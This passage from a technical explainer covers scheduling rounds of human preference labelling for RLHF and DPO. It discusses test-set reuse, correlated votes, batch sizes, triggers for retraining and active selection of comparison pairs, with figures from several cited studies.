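An ordinary significance test eliminated most of the false improvements without any correction for reuse. Taking the highest score each time led to 75 false improvements but ended with almost the same accuracy as REUSE, so the mistakes did little lasting harm. In a labelling pipeline, the main harm might instead be unnecessary releases, or extra rounds that the developer bought because of false gains.

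REUSE hides the test scores from the system proposing changes and shows it only whether each one was accepted. It also requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on, because every decision reveals something about the test set. With one candidate per round and a total false-positive risk of 5%, the first round's test can have a risk of at most 1.25%. The limit falls to about 0.006% for the fifth round's test if the developer accepted all four earlier policies.

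For 2,000 comparisons, this would raise the required win rate from 52.5% in the first round to 54.3% in the fifth, even if the test used its whole allowance. With fresh prompts, the developer could instead allow a 1% risk in each of the five rounds, and the required win rate would stay at 52.6%. Fresh prompts are therefore the better choice when they are easy to get, as they usually are for a product with many users.

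If good prompts are scarce, *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) supports splitting the data when there are few rounds of adaptation. A developer with 10,000 suitable prompts and five planned rounds could set aside 2,000 for each. The developer would need a separate development set to read failures and diagnose faults.

Another approach is to reuse some of the data and correct for the reuse. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) includes such a correction but explains that strengthening it can also block useful updates.

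In practice, reusing a test set has often done less damage than theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements on a single score.

They show that this protection can fail when developers receive results on several criteria. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, detailed feedback produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the attacker saw only new records on one overall score. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, so they are weak evidence about five rounds with a few candidates each. But a team that studies separate scores for safety, style and accuracy has more reason to change its prompts.

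### Votes that are not independent

The cut-offs assume that each vote is a separate piece of evidence. Votes from one labeller often share that person's tastes, such as a liking for long answers, and several votes on one prompt share whatever was unusual about it. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of votes by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of votes in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between votes in the same group. Suppose 20 labellers each make 20 comparisons, with a correlation of 0.05. That corresponds to labellers' true rates of preferring the new policy varying with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The divisor is 1.95, so the 400 votes contain only as much information as 205 independent ones. The z of 2.4 in the worked example falls to 1.7, which is no longer close to Pocock's cut-off.

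Collecting more votes from the same people adds little information. If those 20 labellers complete all 2,000 comparisons, each contributes 100 votes and the divisor rises to 5.95, so the effective total is only 336. The first look would then come after 61% of the information had arrived, not 20%, and cut-offs designed for five equally spaced looks would no longer be correct.

The best remedy is to use many labellers with a few comparisons each, and to collect one vote per prompt unless there is a reason to collect more. With 200 labellers making 10 comparisons each, the same correlation reduces 2,000 votes to about 1,380 effective votes. The developer should also bring in new labellers for each look. If that is impossible, they can calculate one win rate per labeller and base the standard error on how much those rates vary.

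## How should a fixed labelling budget be divided into rounds?

A developer with a budget of 100,000 labels has good reason to collect them over at least two rounds, but the evidence barely favours any particular batch sizes. When Yang and colleagues varied the batch sizes, the best and worst schedules differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The choice of comparisons within each batch can matter more than the batch sizes.

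### Equal batches, growing batches or a pilot

The table shows three ways to spend the same 100,000 labels.

| Plan | Batches | Policy updates before the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Five of 20,000 | 4 |
| Growing | 3,200; 6,500; 12,900; 25,800; 51,600 | 4 |
| Pilot first | 5,000; 95,000 | 1 |

Equal batches are the easiest to arrange with a labelling company. The theoretical guarantee from Kim and colleagues also favours them, because it requires every batch to exceed a minimum size and an equal split makes the smallest batch as large as possible. The AIPO experiment used equal batches of 20,000 pairs.

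The idea of making each batch larger than the last comes from bandit theory, where a small first batch limits the reward lost before the learner has any feedback. That argument is weaker when only the final model's quality matters. But a small first batch also means that fewer labels go to the starting model's responses, which soon differ from those the policy produces.

A small first batch risks producing a useless reward model. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance. Larger reward models needed nearly as many comparisons to pass this threshold, though they noted that some of their other results disagreed. The growing plan's first batch of 3,200 comparisons would only narrowly exceed it.

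Yang and colleagues split 30,000 prompts across three rounds in three ways. They measured win rates against GPT-4's answers, judged first by PairRM, the reward model that had supplied the labels, and then by GPT-4.

| Schedule | Prompts in each round | Win rate, PairRM | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 5,000; 10,000; 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| Equal | 10,000; 10,000; 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
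| Shrinking | 15,000; 10,000; 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

The paper recommends larger early batches, because a better early policy generates better responses for the later rounds. But the benchmark has only 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1 point, and the two judges disagree about which schedule is best. The result is weak evidence against growing batches and barely helps in choosing between equal and shrinking ones.

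Zhao, Ye and colleagues' proof that two rounds can be enough doesn't clearly support the pilot plan, because in its worked examples the first batch is always at least as large as the second. The first batch has to be that large to make the reward model roughly right everywhere. A better argument for a pilot is that it can expose ambiguous instructions, careless labellers and prompts on which both responses are always equally good, before the developer has spent most of the money. Its weakness is that the remaining 95,000 labels are all spent on responses from a policy trained on only 5,000, with no later round to catch faults in the policies that follow.

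A compromise, based on judgment rather than a research result, would be 10,000 labels followed by three batches of 30,000. The first batch is well above the 2,000 threshold, and if the instructions are wrong, the developer loses a tenth of the budget.

The exact size of each round may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines a related decision, how to divide an annotation budget between example answers for supervised fine-tuning and feedback for reinforcement learning. Many splits came within 2–10% of the best one, and the range of good splits was wider for larger models. Good splits for small models also worked for large ones, so a developer might be able to test schedules on a small model first. The experiments did not cover pipelines with several rounds.

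### How the cost of a round limits the number

Another round is worthwhile if it adds more than it costs. By the $\log k$ formula for overoptimisation, $k$ rounds gain $\beta d \log k$ over a single round. If each round costs $c$ in the same units, the net benefit is

$$\beta d \log k - ck$$

One more round adds about $\beta d/k$. This falls to $c$ when

$$k \approx \frac{\beta d}{c}$$

With the earlier illustrative values of $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 7.4$, $\beta d$ is 1.48. The best number of rounds is then about three if each round costs 0.5, and about ten if each costs 0.15.

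The developer can set $c$ to the amount of quality they would give up to avoid one more cycle of waiting, retraining and checking. If scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a model that scores 0.5 points higher wins 62% of comparisons, and one that scores 0.15 points higher wins 54%. A developer who would skip a round unless it produced at least a 54% win rate therefore has a $c$ of about 0.15.

This illustration relies on every assumption behind the formula, including that the reward model is equally good in each round. The answer also depends on the shape of the overoptimisation curve. For the quadratic curve, which fitted the DPO experiments about as well, the best $k$ is $d\sqrt{\beta/c}$. The table compares the two curves after scaling them to give the same gain at eight rounds.

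| Cost of a round | Best number, logarithmic curve | Best number, quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 5 |

The curves differ only when rounds are cheap. Wolf and colleagues saw gains level off after three rounds, which fits the quadratic curve better, but they simulated only four rounds.

Under the logarithmic curve, running too few rounds also loses less than running too many. Using half the best number gives up $0.19\,\beta d$, while using twice as many as is best gives up $0.31\,\beta d$. At a cost of 0.15, five rounds keep about 86% of the net benefit of ten.

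### Updating when the model has changed

A developer could begin a new round when measurements suggest that the policy has changed too much for the old labels to fit, rather than on a fixed schedule. Labelling companies plan their staff weeks ahead, so the developer would usually use the measurements to decide whether to update the policy before the next delivery of labels, not to set the delivery date.

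The easiest candidate to compute for deciding when to end a round is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one whose responses people last compared. It requires no new labels, only the probabilities that both policies give to a sample of responses. In the illustrative example, four equal steps of 1.85 cover the total distance of 7.4. Distance here is the square root of the divergence, so a round would end when the divergence reached $1.85^2$, or about 3.4.

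Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same KL divergence, so one threshold might suit models of different sizes. But they warn that KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a policy has been optimised. A policy can diverge a lot without affecting its score, and a small, well-targeted shift can change its behaviour substantially. Reinforcement learning also produces much more divergence than picking the best of several responses, so each method would need its own threshold. They related quality to divergence but did not use divergence to schedule labelling.

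A more direct test is to have people label a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy and measure how often the reward model agrees with them. With 400 fresh labels, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a 15-point drop in agreement, like the one in CharacterFlywheel's September reward model, would be easy to detect.

Accuracy can also fall because the newer responses are closer in quality and harder for any reward model to rank. Retraining on fresh labels helps to distinguish this from the effect of outdated labels. Meta's October reward model was almost as accurate on the October batch as the September model had been on the September batch, so the newer preferences were still predictable and the old labels were the problem. Meta's figures show that a developer could detect the drop, but because Meta released new versions about once a month, they don't show that waiting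 for a drop works better than following a fixed schedule.

A third possible trigger is disagreement in an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels but with different random starting values. If the models agree about the old responses but disagree about the new ones, the labels probably provide little information about the new ones. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, analyse a similar rule for single comparisons. Their algorithm draws reward models at random from a range of plausible ones and requests a label only if they disagree enough about the pair. They prove that it balances regret and the number of labels near-optimally, but the rule is for choosing which pairs to label, not when to start a round.

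An ensemble can also be unanimous and wrong. If every member has learned to reward citations, they will all approve of an invented one.

The fourth candidate is the growth of information in the reward model's features, as in the determinant rule. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes 512 features from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the values stay comparable when the policy changes. With that many features and 100,000 labels, a trigger that fires whenever the determinant doubles could still allow 3,900 updates. A coarser trigger that fires when the average information per feature (the geometric mean across directions) triples would allow at most four, but it would lose the determinant rule's guarantee on regret.

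Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three and used their measure to steer the policy towards unfamiliar responses. Their final win rate on general prompts was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for ordinary iterative DPO. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used information growth to time their batches, but on a simulated pole-balancing task, not on a language model.

The fresh sample is the only one of these triggers that involves people, so only it can detect a change in what people want. It might make sense to track KL divergence continuously and buy a fresh sample when the divergence passes a threshold.

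### Choosing comparisons before any answers arrive

Within a round, the developer chooses thousands of comparisons without seeing any of the answers, so the pairs need to be varied as well as ones for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. Suppose the model hasn't learned whether people like bullet points. If the developer selects only for uncertainty, the 1,000 most uncertain pairs might all differ mainly in their bullet points, when the first 50 answers would have settled the question.

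Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combine the two using Fisher information, a standard measure of how much data reveals about a model's parameters. For a Bradley–Terry reward model with fixed features, it is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

where $x_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that people prefer the first. The weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 for a pair at 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.05 at 95%. The method, called D-optimal design, looks for the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant.

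Suppose a developer can label 100 pairs and must choose between pairs that differ only in bullet points, with a predicted result of 50%, and pairs that differ only in citations, with a predicted result of 80%. If each feature starts with 1 unit of information, using all 100 labels on bullet points gives a determinant of $26 \times 1 = 26$. Using 50 on each gives $13.5 \times 9 = 121.5$, even though each citation pair is less uncertain.

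The formula also shows that a pair with similar predicted scores is useful only if the two responses are clearly different. If they are almost identical, $x_i$ is close to zero and the pair adds almost nothing, however uncertain the result is.

People may still find it hard to choose between the two items in a pair. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained simulated robots on human comparisons and selected pairs of clips by ensemble disagreement. The two clips often looked identical to people, so Hejna and Sadigh let them skip difficult pairs, added more randomly chosen pairs, and trained the robot for longer between feedback sessions. A labelling project could do the same and record which pairs people skip, since many skips would suggest that the selection rule is favouring pairs whose differences don't matter to people.

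Tests of these ideas on language models have given mixed results. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules, using a large reward model in place of human labellers. At each step, they drew 500 prompts and applied each rule to 20,000 candidate pairs. Two versions of D-optimal design produced the most accurate and most stable reward models. Among batches of 125 to 1,000 labels, smaller ones did better, whereas Xu and colleagues saw no clear gain from splitting their labels more finely. Both studies used fixed responses, so their results apply to refitting a reward model, not to rounds. Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) that D-optimal design does not suit preference data well, and report better results with two methods of their own.

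In 2024, Yang and colleagues went further by updating the policy. Three rounds of 5,000 carefully chosen pairs produced a better model than one round that used all 30,000 prompts, with half as many labels. They credited the choice of prompts, but the three-round version also had fresher responses, and the experiments didn't test the two effects separately.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about which pairs to choose. For each prompt, the team gathered responses from 30 open models and had an AI judge label one pair. The table shows how many percentage points each selection rule added to the starting model's scores.

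| Pairs selected | Average of four benchmarks, after DPO | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted quality gap, with random sampling (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large possible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing pairs only by uncertainty was worse than choosing at random for DPO, and made no clear difference to the reward model. The two quality-gap rules trained a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a clear winner and loser give DPO a less noisy signal. But responses from a pool of 30 models differ much more in quality than responses from a single policy, so a developer in a late round would find fewer pairs with a clear winner.

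These results need not conflict with Yang and colleagues' success with small margins. Their margins came from the policy's own implicit scores, which show what it has not yet learned, while the quality gaps came from a separate reward model. A pair can have both a small margin and a large quality gap if the reward model scores one response much higher but the policy does not yet favour it. Such pairs may be the best ones to label, but neither team tested them.

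Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection had little or no advantage over random selection in online DPO. They used models with up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges, and active selection made each cycle take about 20 times as long. However, their rule picked the pairs with the largest implicit margins, and Yang and colleagues had already found that rule to be worse than random selection. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against active selection in general.

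Selection did make training more stable for one model, Gemma-2B. When Oh and colleagues used randomly chosen pairs to train it to be harmless, some runs collapsed, and average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. Accuracy barely changed with selected pairs. The extra computing time for selection would also matter less in a project that spends weeks waiting for people to label pairs.

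Human labels seem to be most valuable where an AI labeller is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues added human labels to 6% of a set of assistant conversations that an AI had already labelled. The trained policy beat its supervised starting point 49.2% of the time with AI labels alone, 52.5% when they chose the conversations for human labelling at random, and 58.1% when they chose conversations the AI had probably mislabelled.

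The developer also has to decide which policies write the two responses. Wu and Sun pair the newest policy with the one before it, because two responses from the same policy become more alike as that policy becomes more predictable. Zhang and colleagues found that pairing two responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% for pairing the previous policy with the starting model. Both teams favour recent policies, and the starting model is probably a poor choice for comparison by the later rounds.

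For a batch of 30,000 pairs, one cautious plan would be to choose 20,000 informative and varied pairs and draw the other 10,000 at random, though these proportions are a judgment. The random part limits the damage if the selection rule is bad and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward model's accuracy.

### When to plan more rounds, or fewer

New tasks call for more rounds, because the starting policy may rarely produce good responses and the first reward model will have to extrapolate a long way. Labels from related tasks can help. After Hejna and Sadigh trained their reward model on ten earlier robot tasks, it needed about a twentieth as many comparisons to learn a new task. They expected starting from scratch to work better for a very different task.

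Another reason to hold back part of the budget is that the labelling instructions may change. Suppose a developer tells labellers to favour thorough answers and, after 40,000 labels, decides that users want short ones. Training on the old labels would push the model towards longer answers than users want, and a larger batch under the old instructions would have made this worse. The developer can relabel some of the old pairs and collect new ones, but only if there is money left, and a one-round plan spends it all on the first batch.

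Labellers' standards can also drift while the instructions stay the same, particularly if the labellers change. Yang and colleagues cite this as one reason for using a reward model instead of human labellers. To detect drift, a developer can include the same 500 pairs in every round. If labellers prefer the longer response in 70% of those pairs in the first round and 62% in the third, the standard error of the change is about 3 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the responses are the same, either the labellers or their understanding of the task must have changed. Over four rounds, this check uses 2% of the budget.

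If labellers' standards have changed and the new standard is the right one, the developer needs a round of labels that reflect it. If labellers have become careless, the developer should retrain them first, because another round would only produce more bad labels. Spreading a project over more months gives standards more time to drift.

Narrow style tasks need fewer rounds. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment on positive tone, for example, online collection had no advantage. The policy stayed close to its starting point, so $d$ was small, and in the cost model a small $d$ means a small $k$.

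Slow expert labelling has the same effect because it raises $c$. If doctors take six weeks to return each batch, ten rounds would last more than a year, while two would take about three months. The long wait also leaves time to choose each batch carefully, so a selection method that takes 20 times as long to run may be worth using.
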